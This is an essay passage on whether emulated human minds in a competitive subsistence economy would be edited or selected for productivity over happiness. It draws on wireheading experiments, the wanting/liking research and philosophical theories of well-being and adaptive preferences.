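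He also thinks copying would remove a selfish reason for treating workers well. Employers today often can't tell a lazy worker from one doing their best, so they offer rewards to draw out effort. An owner of emulations could make a few dozen copies of a worker, give them life-or-death reasons to excel and see what they achieved. The owner could then threaten every other copy with horrible pain for doing worse.

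Caplan makes a different prediction at Econlib (2016). He says docile slaves are more profitable because their owners don't have to spend resources frightening them. Slave owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers" for this reason, and he thinks emulation would produce obedience more quickly. An owner has little use for threats against workers who are already docile, so docility removes one reason to make them suffer, but it doesn't give the owner a reason to make them happy. Caplan considers his scenario a great outcome because he doubts that emulations would be conscious.

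Hanson found little emphasis on docility when he reviewed research on how people choose employees and how they once chose slaves. In personality research, docility is linked mainly to neuroticism, which makes people less productive, but also to agreeableness, which helps in most jobs. He thinks emulations are best compared to the few hundred most productive people alive, and that threats of pain don't drive those people. Even where slavery was common, owners gave slaves in complex jobs more freedom and let them keep some of what they earned. These examples weaken the case for constant threats, though they don't show that owners would choose pleasant moods.

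Thin margins also make slaves harder to supervise at a profit. The reader who compared slave and free prices notes that if a worker earns 0.1% more than she costs, monitoring that costs 0.1% uses up the whole surplus. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan, says that an owner who checked once each human day would leave workers unsupervised for three or four of their own years, about as long as the longest sea voyages of past centuries. He expects emulated managers to do most of the supervising and to feel some empathy for their workers.

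But the first reader also describes how an owner could use fear almost for free. He could raise one emulation in an extremely punishing environment, then copy her and falsely threaten to punish the copies. They would remember her punishment and might work hard to avoid it. The owner would pay to run that environment only once, just as he could pay once to produce a good mood, and every copy would start with the effects. If terror raised output at all, zero slack would not stop owners from using it, and competition might even force them to.

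### Loyal groups of copies

In a 2010 paper, Shulman predicts that the most successful workers would belong to "superorganisms", groups of related emulations who are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. For each short job, the group would start a copy of a worker from a snapshot saved when she was most productive, then delete the copy when the job was done. The copy would accept deletion because another copy could carry on her projects. Shulman thinks this method could increase output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour.

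People might not need much editing to accept being deleted and replaced by a copy. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted, or leaned towards, the view that a person survives when a machine destroys her body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. A group of emulations could test its members' loyalty in staged situations and replace copies before their values had time to drift.

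A gain that large would matter far more than a 1% mood edit. Suppose a loyal lawyer did twice as much work as her rivals, who earn just enough to cover their costs of 10. She would earn 20, and an edit that took 1% of her output would still leave her 9.80 after costs. If the group made as many copies as it could, wages would fall until this surplus disappeared. But Shulman argues that members with shared values could hold back from copying and keep the profits. He suggests that a group might spend them on more research or other projects, which could include making its members happy.

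Shulman expects rival groups to keep competitive pressure on one another. If an edit raised output but sometimes caused insanity or changed people's values, a group that refused it might fall below subsistence. So a group that began by caring about its members might adopt edits that made them care less.

Hanson doubts that the benefits of large-scale loyalty would outweigh its drawbacks. Copies who keep returning to one saved state can't build up the skills that different jobs teach, and those skills may be hard to merge into one mind. He thinks property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the same benefits with fewer drawbacks. If so, moods would depend more on individual contracts than on what large groups of copies wanted.

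### How perfect would competition have to be?

Hanson has allowed for wages as high as about four times the cost of hardware, though his apparent guess is much lower, at 10% above subsistence. A commenter at Overcoming Bias argues that wages should fall all the way to hardware costs, because anyone who won't do what it takes to earn the last dollar can't pay for her next period of computing time. We can use the lawyer's invented productivity curve to see how much these differences matter.

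| Earnings at the most productive mood | Largest loss of output she could afford | Points above the most productive mood |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% above running costs | 0.1% | 0.3 |
| 1% above | 1% | 1.0 |
| 10% above | 9.1% | 3.1 |
| Twice running costs | 50% | 7.2 |
| Four times running costs | 75% | 8.8 |

The last two rows extrapolate the curve far beyond the range where it is reliable. But a 1% cost that would ruin a worker who only breaks even is minor for one who earns 10% more than she costs.

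A faster-growing rival can gain on her even if she has slack. The two lineages above grew at different rates even though both could pay their costs, because both spent all their earnings on more copies. If the rival spent 1% of its output on holidays instead of copies, it would grow no faster than the lineage that gave up 1% for a better mood. The selection argument therefore works only if rivals reinvest nearly everything and there are enough rounds for the difference to add up.

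Alexander's prediction depends on the strongest assumptions: that competition is almost perfect, that engineers can remove unwanted traits cleanly, and that nobody can coordinate to stop them. Caplan's requires much less, since even an owner with no competitors could copy docile people if the law allowed it.

Bostrom's argument about owners doesn't depend on perfect competition either. A monopolist who cares only about profit would also choose the most productive mood, although he could afford a kinder one.

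## Would edited minds stop working, or work without enjoyment?

An emulated lawyer who could turn up her own pleasure might stop drafting contracts and do only that. This is usually called wireheading, after the wires that researchers began putting into rats' brains in the 1950s. An employer who controlled the settings would make sure she kept working, but he could do that by making her want to work more, which might not make her enjoy it more.

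### Rats with a pedal

The psychologist James Olds found the effect by accident. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), he let a rat with an electrode in its brain loose in an open field and pressed a button to give it a quarter-second of current. The rat kept going back to the spot where it had received the last shock. In *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, Olds and Milner (1954) let rats turn on the current themselves by pressing a lever. According to NeuWrite West's *Olds & Milner, 1954*, they counted the 30-second intervals that contained at least one press, first with the current connected and then without it. If a rat pressed more often with the current on, they concluded that the stimulation felt good.

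Olds (1958), in *Self-Stimulation of the Brain*, gave hourly rates, which depended heavily on where the electrode was.

| Site of the electrode | Presses per hour |
|---|---|
| None (the pedal did nothing) | about 25 in the first hour, then 5 or fewer |
| Front of the forebrain | about 200 |
| Front of the hypothalamus | 400 to 1,100 |
| Preoptic area | about 3,000 |
| Back of the hypothalamus | about 5,000 |
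| Tegmentum, in the midbrain | up to 7,000 |

Rats pressing a pedal to stimulate their brains have reached almost two presses a second. Well-fed rats would cross a grid that shocked their feet to reach the pedal, and they put up with much more pain than rats that hadn't eaten for 24 hours did to reach food. One rat with an electrode in its hypothalamus pressed more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then carried on at the same rate.

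Other rats lost interest after a while. One with an electrode in the septal area of the forebrain pressed the pedal about 1,000 times a day, whether it had the pedal for one hour or all 24. So an engineer who wanted to give the lawyer her own control might be able to connect it to a part of her brain where she would eventually lose interest in the stimulation.

### People with their own switch

Robert Heath's group at Tulane University repeated the experiment on a person in 1963. *When "altering brain function" becomes "mind control"* (Koivuniemi and Otto, 2014) describes how the group implanted electrodes in eight parts of a 35-year-old man's brain and gave him a lever and a button to operate them. The researchers kept changing which electrodes the controls worked and how strong the current was. They didn't report that he had consented or understood what the experiment was for.

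In 1964 Heath reported that stimulating the septal region sexually aroused 54 patients to varying degrees, though none had an orgasm. *Bilateral cortical representation of orgasmic ecstasy localized by depth electrodes* notes that researchers still disagree about whether such stimulation gives pleasure or only a craving for more stimulation.

The clearest human case of wireheading is a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her right thalamus. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy and colleagues, 1986) describes her case, and Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) quotes that account. At her worst she stimulated herself all day and neglected her family and her hygiene. She developed a chronic ulcer on the finger she used to turn the dial, and she often tampered with the device to get more current. Several times she begged someone to limit her access, and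 each time she soon demanded the device back. In the last two years she had frequent attacks of anxiety and became almost completely inactive.

She doesn't seem to have been blissful. Her case shows that a person can lose interest in everything except stimulation, but it is weak evidence of how often this would happen, since most patients with electrodes don't behave this way. In *Wireheading Done Right* (2016), the consciousness researcher Andrés Gómez Emilsson argues that people feel compelled to press the button when they are suffering but can leave it alone when they already feel good. If he is right, a cheerful lawyer would be less at risk of this than a miserable one.

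### Why wireheads would be rare

Competition would quickly eliminate most wireheads. The contract lawyer has 0.53 left each day after running costs of 10. If she saved all of it for 100 days, she could afford just over five days of doing nothing but enjoying herself before she could no longer pay for her hardware. If someone else owned her, they would replace her with a copy from a snapshot well before that. Apart from a few with large savings, wireheads would disappear much faster than the lineage in the previous section that lost 1% of its output each round.

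People might still drift into permanent bliss. In *Technology will destroy human nature*, Kaj Sotala imagines someone who has a bad day and edits her brain to feel slightly better all the time. This makes permanent bliss seem less unappealing, so she makes another small edit, and then another. The lawyer's first edit might even improve her work, and she would have no obvious point at which to stop until she began losing clients.

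If every emulation that stops working disappears, we learn that the remaining ones work, but not how they feel. Some will have resisted the temptation to wirehead because they have good self-control or love their jobs, and others because pleasure never tempted them much. An owner who had lost several copies to wireheading could keep later copies working by taking away their access to the mood controls, or by dulling their capacity for pleasure so that the controls were less attractive.

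Sotala compares the long-run danger to a 1967 experiment by the biologist Sol Spiegelman. Spiegelman put a strand of viral RNA in a dish with everything it needed to copy itself, and repeatedly moved some of the copies to a fresh dish. The RNA no longer had to infect anything, so shorter strands, which copied faster, took over. After 74 generations, the RNA had shrunk from 4,500 bases to 220. Pleasure might disappear in the same way if it used resources and did no useful work. But RNA can lose bases easily, whereas nobody knows whether an engineer could remove pleasure from an emulated brain without damaging the rest of it, or whether doing so would save much money.

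### Wanting without liking

A rat that presses a pedal 7,000 times an hour clearly wants something, but it may not be enjoying itself. Experiments by the psychologist Kent Berridge suggested that dopamine does not produce enjoyment, although most researchers, including Berridge, had long assumed that it did.

He needed a measure of pleasure that didn't require the animal to work for anything, so he watched rats' faces. Human babies lick their lips when they taste something sweet and gape when they taste something bitter, and apes, monkeys and rats react similarly. In *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, Robinson and Berridge (2024) recall that they expected dopamine-blocking drugs to make rats react less to sugar, but the drugs made no difference.

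Researchers destroyed 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of some rats' brains. These rats never chose to eat, drink or pursue any other reward, but when researchers put a sweet solution into their mouths, they licked their lips as much as other rats, which is a sign of enjoyment. They could also learn to dislike a taste they had previously liked, and a drug that didn't act on dopamine could make them like a sweet taste more. When researchers stimulated the dopamine system instead, rats pursued and ate more food but showed no sign of enjoying it more.

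Berridge concluded that dopamine produces wanting, a pull towards rewards and anything that signals them, and that liking depends on something else. The two usually go together, but they can separate in humans too. People with Parkinson's disease, who are short of dopamine, gave normal ratings to sugar and milkshakes even when they were too apathetic to seek them out. Some Parkinson's drugs stimulate dopamine receptors directly, and up to 45% of patients who take them may develop strong new urges, such as to gamble, shop or binge on food. Some patients crave their medication and take far more than prescribed, although they like it no more than other patients do.

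Animals can also come to want something unpleasant. In another experiment, researchers stimulated part of the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, whenever a rat came across a rod that gave it mildly painful shocks. Rats normally avoid such a rod after touching it once or twice, but these rats hovered over it, touched it repeatedly, and climbed over a barrier to get back to it. As far as the researchers could tell, the rats still found the shocks unpleasant.

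Someone who saw only these rats climbing the barrier would think they loved the rod. Similarly, an owner who knew only that a lawyer was eager for her next contract could wrongly conclude that she enjoyed her work.

### How secure is the distinction?

The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls is sceptical that wanting and liking are separate. In *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025), he calls the separation "apparent". He argues that genes specify goals, such as sweet food, and that the same specification makes an animal both work for the food and feel good on getting it, so the two responses don't have to evolve separately. In his view, much of what Berridge calls wanting is a learned tendency to approach things that signal a reward.

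If Rolls is right, turning up dopamine might give an emulated mind the drive to work without the pleasure. Making a finished contract a basic goal, as sweet food is for us, might produce both. Unfortunately, turning up dopamine seems much easier, since nobody knows how to write a new goal into a brain.

Other critics doubt that a rat's facial expressions show what it feels. The neuroscientist Joseph LeDoux thinks an emotion is always a conscious feeling, and that the only reliable way to learn about it is to ask. On this view, when a rat licks its lips after tasting sugar, we know it has reacted but can't know whether it felt anything. Berridge (2018), in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, replies that we can't be certain of other people's feelings either, so it is a double standard to demand certainty only for animals.

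He also thinks asking people how they feel is less reliable than it seems. In one experiment, thirsty people were shown happy faces too briefly to notice them. Their reports of their mood didn't change, but they poured themselves more of a fruit drink, drank more of it and were willing to pay more for it than people who had been shown neutral faces. Angry faces had the opposite effect.

This is a good reply to LeDoux, but it makes emulations harder to assess. If people can have a positive reaction without feeling it, an engineer who saw activity in a worker's pleasure circuits couldn't be sure that she felt any pleasure. He could ask her, but an edit might change what she says as well as what she feels. This uncertainty would matter to anyone who thinks pleasure is a subjective feeling of niceness, as *Can they Feel?* assumes when discussing patients who are aware but can't communicate.

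The basic distinction between wanting and liking seems fairly safe, because it rests on Parkinson's patients' verbal ratings of milkshakes as well as on rats. How far wanting and liking can diverge in people is less clear. Robinson and Berridge think that wanting something you don't like at all may be possible only in a few extreme cases of addiction. More often, wanting grows more than liking does. In a study that followed drinkers for ten years, those who developed an alcohol problem came to want alcohol more, while their liking for it stayed high. So if a lawyer's drive were turned up, she would probably enjoy her work about as much as before, but want to do it far more than that enjoyment could explain.

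### What an employer would buy

Suppose engineers offer the lawyer's employer two edits. One increases her drive to work and raises her output by 5%. The other makes every hour of work more enjoyable but leaves her output the same. The research for each edit would cost 0.10 per copy per day when spread across all the copies that would use it.

| Edits bought | Output | Left after running costs and research |
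|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10.53 | 0.53 |
| Enjoyment only | 10.53 | 0.43 |
| Drive only | 11.06 | 0.96 |
| Both | 11.06 | 0.86 |

An employer who cares only about returns buys the first edit and not the second, unless enjoyment also raises output.

Enjoyment may also be useful because animals learn what to pursue partly by finding out what they like. A worker who got no pleasure from anything might eventually lose interest in her job or become interested in the wrong things. But copying weakens this protection too. An owner could let one trainee enjoy her work until she was devoted to it, then save a snapshot and run copies of it without the enjoyment. In both rats and people, drugs can strengthen wanting for years after the last dose, and a spur would need its wanting to last only an hour.

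The owner could also give fewer rewards by making them unpredictable. Rats are drawn more strongly to a signal that leads to a reward half the time than to one that always does. If emulated lawyers reacted the same way, a burst of pleasure after a random half of their contracts could motivate them better than one after every contract, while giving them half as much pleasure.

A worker in this state could still do flexible, intelligent work, though the strong drive may leave little attention for anything else. Robinson and Berridge point out that people with addictions often show a lot of ingenuity. They have to find money, locate a dealer and negotiate a purchase, and the problems are different every day.

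Wanting strongly to work without enjoying it might not feel too bad. Looking forward to something can be pleasant in itself, and *Wireheading Done Right* counts the excitement of anticipation as a kind of euphoria. A lawyer who wants above all to finish contracts also gets what she wants several times a day, unlike someone who craves a drug she can't afford. But starving people want food intensely and constantly think and dream about it, and few would call this pleasant. Whether strong wanting feels more like excitement or hunger probably depends on how easily it can be satisfied, and an employer might find that workers did the most when the desire was never quite satisfied.

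### Minds that love life and aren't happy

Selection could have the same effect as editing. Stuart Armstrong, a mathematician who worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued this about Hanson's scenario in an online post, "Malthusian copying: mass death of unhappy life-loving uploads" ("uploads" are emulations). Copying at subsistence wages favours emulations who want to keep living, whether or not they are happy.

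Armstrong also points out that many of them would die against their will. If pay is only just enough on average, a run of bad luck is fatal. Suppose an emulation has no savings, and each job is equally likely to leave her one unit richer or one unit poorer. If she is switched off as soon as she is in debt, her chance of surviving is 50% for the first job, 25% for ten jobs and 8% for a hundred. Insurance would help, but it costs money to run, and a rival without it could charge slightly less.

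Hanson replied that Armstrong seemed to think most animals, and most humans in history, had lives not worth living. If so, Hanson said, Armstrong must see his own life as a rare exception, and might wonder whether it justified all the suffering of his ancestors. Hanson also said that any competitive world contains a lot of death if we define death broadly enough, but that this doesn't mean individuals often feel terror at the prospect. Whether they do would depend on their psychology and on how they thought about death.

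The second point is good, because a spur who sees her end as forgetting an afternoon may not fear it. The first is weaker. Armstrong answered that he would have preferred earlier people to have better lives rather than for there to be more of them, which doesn't imply that their lives were bad. He also said that he would welcome a future with very different people in it, as long as it wasn't full of death, with little choice and possibly a lot of pain. Hanson has since been less combative. In a passage that *Superintelligence 18* quotes, he says that if people study his scenario in detail and still want to disown these descendants, he can't confidently say that they are wrong.

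### Is wanting to live evidence of a good life?

Others in these debates took a middle position. One argued that wanting to live is some evidence, though imperfect, of a life worth living. He thought the evidence would be stronger if emulations also wanted more copies of themselves and wanted to run faster. He also expected them to use whatever means they had to enjoy life more.

But people can want to live for other reasons. A translator in her fifties said she wasn't sure whether the good in her life had outweighed the bad. If someone offered to create another person to live the same life, she would ask why on earth they wanted to. She still didn't want to die, partly because she had a husband and a cat, and a holiday to look forward to, and partly because dying would probably be very unpleasant. Someone else knew several people who didn't consider their lives worth living but stayed alive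 to make the world better.

Agreeing to be copied is even weaker evidence. Another commenter observed that an egoist who doesn't identify with his copies might agree to almost anything on their behalf, because he won't have to live their lives.

The sceptic who raised the question asked what could count as evidence on the other side. If emulations who want copies always take over, the population would want copies whether its members were happy or miserable. This objection is serious, but how serious depends on why the emulations want copies.

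Suppose a company could scan 2,000 people, half of whom would have good lives as emulations. In that half, 950 would agree to be copied, compared with 400 in the other half. If the company uses everyone who agrees, it has 1,350 workers, and 70% of them have good lives. Selection has raised the share above half because it favors people who want to live, and most of them want to live because they enjoy it. Now suppose an engineer edits all 2,000 so that 990 in each half agree. Only 50% of the workers then have good lives, and their eagerness is no longer evidence that they do.

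Hanson's scenario is closer to the first case because it relies more on choosing whom to scan than on editing them, so his optimism is more reasonable than his critics allow. But the hopeful proposal needs powerful editing. If engineers can make poor workers happy, they can probably also make unhappy workers want to live, and then neither a worker's enthusiasm nor her wish for more copies would be good evidence of how she feels. Offering her the chance to skip an afternoon wouldn't show whether she enjoys it either, because she might want to work without enjoying it, like a rat that climbs a barrier to reach a painful rod.

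### Tying pleasure to real achievements

A design that kept people both happy and working would have to stop them from giving themselves pleasure directly, but still ensure that they felt some. The simplest idea is to connect strong pleasure to real events, so that the lawyer feels wonderful only when she finishes a contract.

Experiments on rats suggest that this would motivate her. Olds also put rats in a maze with the pedal at the far end. Their first run took more than 100 seconds on average. The first run took 50 seconds on the second day, 30 on the third and 12 on the fourth, although they had received no stimulation since the day before. They remembered the reward and went straight to it. In a simple runway, rats ran much faster for stimulation than for food.

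The maze worked because the rats had no other way to the pedal. A lawyer could more easily get the reward without doing the work well, because she is cleverer than a rat and a contract is easier to fake than a run through a maze. If a client's signature sets off the pleasure, she may come to care more about getting signatures than about drafting well. Someone would have to check her work, which costs money. Ordinary bonuses are known to cause the same problem, but pure bliss would give her much more reason to cheat.

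The design also lets the employer decide how much pleasure to give. He could give a lot, but the maze experiment shows only that stimulation made rats run. An edit that made the lawyer want to finish contracts, but gave her no pleasure when she did, might make her work just as fast.

### Locking the controls

Another possibility is to let an emulated mind adjust its own mood within limits. Portenoy's patient tried a version of this when she asked someone to keep the device from her. It failed because she wanted the device too much to keep to her decision and could always ask for it back.

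Robinson and Berridge explain that this is so hard because someone with a compulsion can often resist it, but she has to resist every time, and one failure may be enough. If the lawyer resisted 99.9% of temptations and met ten a day, her chance of getting through 100 days without giving in would be only 37%.

Software could provide a better lock. She could set a maximum that nobody could change for a year, or make any change take effect only after a week, during which she could cancel it. A reliable lock might stop her from wanting to open it. Flight attendants who smoke typically don't crave a cigarette during a long flight, when they know they can't have one. The craving comes near the end, when they will soon be able to smoke. This suggests that a maximum she could never exceed would be easier to live with than one she could exceed on Fridays.

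A lock can stop the lawyer from wireheading, but it doesn't guarantee her a minimum of pleasure. If her employer designs the lock or holds a spare key, he can use it to adjust her mood to increase her output. If she controls the lock herself, a rival could still offer clients a copy of someone who set her own maximum pleasure lower and so works slightly more.

### Wireheading in rotation

Gómez Emilsson's design is the most ambitious. He distinguishes fast euphoria, the excitement of stimulants or of expecting something wonderful, from slow euphoria, the relaxation of a massage or an opioid. He adds a third kind, spiritual euphoria, which comes from how a person sees life as a whole. When people try to sustain any of these by ordinary means, the feeling tends to fade with use and be followed by its opposite. Stimulants in particular can also narrow a person's interests to a few repetitive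 activities.

His solution is to rewire the brain so that each kind of euphoria becomes less rewarding as it continues and makes another kind easier to reach. Someone might wake up full of energy and work intensely all morning, feel creative and spiritual in the afternoon, and relax completely in the evening, which would prepare her for another energetic morning. She would never drop below hedonic zero or want to stay in one state for too long. This deals with wireheading more elegantly than a lock does, because she has no reason to keep seeking the same pleasure. Olds found a similar effect in the septal area, where rats eventually had enough stimulation.

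Nobody knows how to build it. Gómez Emilsson expects the research to cost billions of dollars and occupy hundreds of thousands of researchers over the coming centuries. He also recognises that people like this would have to compete with "pure replicators", minds that don't care how they or anyone else feels and put everything into surviving and multiplying. He hopes that his happy explorers could earn a living by discovering valuable states of consciousness and selling instructions for reaching them. This might work while some customers want to feel better, but he admits that a society of pure replicators would have no use for the instructions.

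Copying causes a further problem, which his essay doesn't address. The design makes a person happy and productive over a whole day, but an employer doesn't have to run an emulation for a whole day. He could save a snapshot of the lawyer at the start of her energetic morning, run copies of her and end them at noon. If fast euphoria felt as good as Gómez Emilsson thinks, those mornings might still be very pleasant. But the employer would now be running only her most productive hours, and he could start adjusting those for output too.

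## Would a happy life made by editing be good and authentic?

Suppose the edit works as well as anyone could hope. The contract lawyer drafts for 15 of her 16 waking hours and owns nothing, and an engineer has edited her to feel deeply content. She isn't pretending, and she both wants to do her work and enjoys it. Before the edit, she found the days long, missed playing the cello and was sometimes angry about how little she was paid.

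People who dislike this picture usually object to several things at once. They may think that her life is bad for her, however it feels, that whoever edited her wronged her, or that her contentment keeps her from making a complaint she would be right to make. One of these objections can hold when the others don't. In *Against Willing Servitude*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2024) mentions a husband who changes his wife's restaurant order while she is away from the table, because he thinks she should eat something healthier. He can wrong her even if the change leaves her no worse off. And a woman born with a cheerful temperament may put up with bad pay that she ought to protest, even though nobody wronged her by making her cheerful and her life may be going well.

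### How good is her life for her?

Hedonism is the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it. To use invented figures, suppose each of the lawyer's 15 hours of work used to feel like −1 and her one free hour like 4, so her day came to −11. If the edit makes her content for all 16 hours, and contentment feels like 5, her day comes to 80. A rich human with friends, a garden and a varied day that averages 3 gets only 48, so a hedonist has to call the lawyer's day better. Her poverty would matter only if it made her feel worse, and after the edit it doesn't. On this view, the only thing the edit can't give her is more time, so if she is a spur who ends after an hour, her total is just 5.

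According to desire theories, her life goes well if she gets what she wants, and a better mood doesn't give her that. If she still wants to play the cello and never can, her desire is frustrated even though she feels fine about it. The engineer could also remove the desire. Suppose she wanted five things and had two of them, interesting work and the respect of her colleagues. If the engineer deletes the other three desires, she has everything she wants without having gained anything new. If we count only satisfied desires, her score is 2 both before and after. If we also subtract frustrated desires, it rises from −1 to 2.

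The engineer could instead give the lawyer a passion for well-drafted clauses, which she could satisfy many times a day. Shulman and Bostrom note that some theories of well-being exclude unreasonable desires, such as an obsession with counting blades of grass. Others require that the person endorse the desire, or that it affect what she notices and what makes her smile or feel tense. They think digital minds could probably meet these conditions. The lawyer seems to meet them, since contracts are more worth caring about than blades of grass and she is glad to care about them. But an engineer who can install a desire can presumably also install her approval of it.

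According to objective-list theories, some things are good for us whatever we feel about them. Typical lists include knowledge, achievement, friendship, moral virtue, the appreciation of beauty and often pleasure. Editing can help an emulated person get some of these goods, because people learn and make friends more easily when they aren't exhausted or miserable. But editing her moods doesn't change whether her friends are loyal or her contract is sound.

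Her work may give her real achievements. Shulman and Bostrom describe one account on which the value of an achievement depends on how far it results from practical reason, so negotiating a difficult settlement would count for more than stamping forms. They also suggest that the basic parts of friendship may be loyalty, mutual understanding and a shared history. Friendship is harder for her because frequent copying interferes with that history. If her employer restarts her from the same snapshot every morning, a colleague may have known her for years while she thinks they met last week.

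So on most such lists she has some of what makes a life good, but little leisure, no music and not much say in how she lives. Someone who holds this view can agree that contentment has improved her life but deny that it has made her life good. They disagree with the hedonist about whether anything besides her feelings matters to how her life goes.

### Would you plug in?

The best-known argument that something besides feelings matters comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who in 1974 imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* explains that his 1989 version offers this for the rest of your life. You would seem to write a great poem or love someone who loved you back, and you would forget that you had entered a machine. If only feelings matter, you should accept. Most people refuse, and for decades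 philosophers took this as a decisive objection to hedonism.

More recently, researchers have asked whether people refuse because they value reality or because they don't want to give up the life they have. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed the scenario by asking students to imagine learning that their present life was a simulation, and to say whether they would leave it for reality. When the real life was worse, hardly any said they would. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, compares this result with his own surveys of first-year students, some of which asked them to advise a stranger called Boris.

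| Situation | Answers that favoured reality |
|---|---|
| You could enter Nozick's machine | 84% (66 of 79) |
| You are already in a machine, and your real life is worse | 13% (3 of 24) |
| Boris could enter a machine | 52% (48 of 93) |
| Boris could enter, and has unknowingly spent half his life in one | 40% (49 of 124) |

The real life in the second row was unpleasant, so the first two rows differ in more than what people were used to. The sample of 24 students is also small. The last two rows are a fairer comparison. Removing Boris's attachment to an entirely real life reduced support for reality by about 12 percentage points, though a difference of that size could just about be due to chance. Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, attributes the usual refusal to status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. De Brigard (2025),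 in *Reality Doesn’t Matter*, also mentions aversion to risk and points out that some people find meaning in virtual worlds such as Second Life.

Preferring to keep one's current life isn't always irrational. The philosopher Basil Smith objected that anyone who leaves De Brigard's machine loses everyone they know, and his own experiments suggested that this loss made the bias look larger than it was. Some people also refused Nozick's machine for reasons his story rules out. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused in one study gave reasons such as the machine breaking down, though the story says that it works perfectly. These refusals therefore don't conclusively refute hedonism. The results don't establish hedonism either, and Weijers thinks his least biased version of the thought experiment gives no strong evidence in either direction.

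Even if Nozick was right about the experience machine, the lawyer is not in one. Her office is virtual, but she knows that. Her clients exist, the contracts bind them, and her colleagues are emulations with thoughts of their own. If she believes she drafted a good contract today, she is correct. Her situation is closer to taking a pill that improves your mood while leaving you in the real world. In one survey, about half of respondents were willing to take such a pill, compared with 29% who would enter the machine.

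Her situation resembles the machine in that she would feel her life was going well even if her colleagues despised her or her contracts were worthless. For most of us, that feeling is some evidence that life is going well. She might misjudge her own life by relying on it, for example by taking her contentment as a sign that she had enough friends.

### Learning to like what you can get

Poor people sometimes become content without anyone editing their moods, and philosophers disagree about what this contentment is worth. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster described the fable's fox, who can't reach some grapes and decides that he doesn't want them. Elster called this adaptive preference formation. The fox doesn't notice it happening, and he would want the grapes again if he could reach them. Elster contrasted this with deliberately training yourself to want what you can have, as a Stoic might.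 He thought adaptive preferences were a problem for utilitarians, because satisfying people's wants is a poor measure of justice if injustice has shaped those wants.

In *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985), the economist Amartya Sen gave as an example a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, that asked widows and widowers about their health. Sen thought widows were particularly likely to be deprived, yet only 2.5% of those surveyed said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with nearly half of the widowers. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, who spent decades carrying bricks at a kiln in Kerala. Only men could be promoted to better-paid work there, and she saw no point in getting upset about it. Nussbaum would judge such a life by what the woman is able to do and be, including whether she can stay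 healthy, play and have some control over her surroundings.

By that standard the lawyer is badly off, and her contentment doesn't show otherwise. It is even weaker evidence than Jayamma's acceptance, which was at least a response to her life and might have ended if her life had got bad enough. An engineer could have set the lawyer's contentment before she saw her office.

But adapted preferences aren't necessarily worthless. Donald Bruckner argued in a 2009 paper, "In Defense of Adaptive Preferences", that many of them are rational, and that what matters is whether the person endorses them on reflection. Someone who can't afford to travel and comes to love the hills near his home has lost nothing by adapting, and it would be odd to tell him that his pleasure doesn't count.

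Serene Khader's reply, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), is more cautious. She rejects the idea that deprived people who accept their lot have stopped thinking for themselves. Often they are knowingly choosing the best of the poor options they have. She objects only to preferences that conflict with a person's basic flourishing, formed in bad conditions, and would probably change if the person had better conditions and a chance to reconsider.

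With emulations, someone could test this in a way that nobody could with Jayamma. They could start a second copy of the lawyer, give her a year with money, a cello and plenty of free time, then ask whether she wanted her old life back. If she said no, that would be good evidence that she had been content only because she had nothing better. If she said yes, the result would be harder to interpret. She might really love the work, as some lawyers do, or the edit might be strong enough to make her prefer it to anything else. Bruckner's test has the same weakness, since the engineer may have edited what she endorses. Both tests can still help, but they work best when the edit changes only her mood and not her judgement.

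The adaptive-preference objection is therefore strongest against the claim that her contentment proves her conditions are acceptable. It gives less reason to think the contentment itself is bad for her. If two workers live in the same bad conditions, the one who suffers less is better off in at least one way, and Sen and Nussbaum would not disagree.

### Is the contentment really hers?

The debate over antidepressants in the 1990s dealt with a similar question. In *Listening to Prozac* (1993), the psychiatrist Peter Kramer described a patient he called Tess, who became more confident and sociable on the drug than she had ever been. When she stopped taking it and her old shyness returned, she said she was no longer herself. If her own opinion counts, the drug had let the real Tess appear for the first time.

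The philosopher Carl Elliott imagined a different patient, an accountant in suburban Chicago who looks at his house and his lawnmower and wonders whether this is all there is. A drug might cheer him up, but Elliott thought his unhappiness could be a reasonable response to an empty life. *Beyond Therapy*, a 2003 report by the President's Council on Bioethics, made a related objection, that drugs could separate happiness from the deeds and relationships that normally give rise to it. The council thought we want our happiness to be about something, not only to feel happy.

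Both worries apply to the lawyer, but more to some of her contentment than to the rest. If she is pleased with a contract because it is good, her pleasure is about something, and the edit has only made that pleasure stronger. If she is just as content when a contract fails and the client loses his house, her feelings no longer respond to what happens in her life. The objection is much weaker against an edit that works by gradients of bliss, and keeps the differences between her good and bad days, than against one that holds her at 5 whatever happens.

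In *Group Pressures for Technological Mood Management*, the sociologist and bioethicist James Hughes doubts that an unhappy true self lies beneath an induced happy mood. He accepts that we sometimes seem to observe our own feelings from a distance, but he says this observer is calm, not secretly angry while the rest of us is happy. He considers an induced emotion as authentic as any other because it is the only one the person has at the time.

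That seems right about a mood that lasts, but Hughes also considers one that wears off. One person who took a drug to stay serene through a difficult day at work might feel disgusted that evening that she hadn't stood up for herself, while another might be grateful that she hadn't lost her temper. He quotes Mark Walker, who takes "authentic" to mean in accordance with a person's own values, goals and beliefs. If the lawyer's employer turned off the edit at the end of each day, we could learn how she felt about it, but an employer who feared her answer would leave the edit on.

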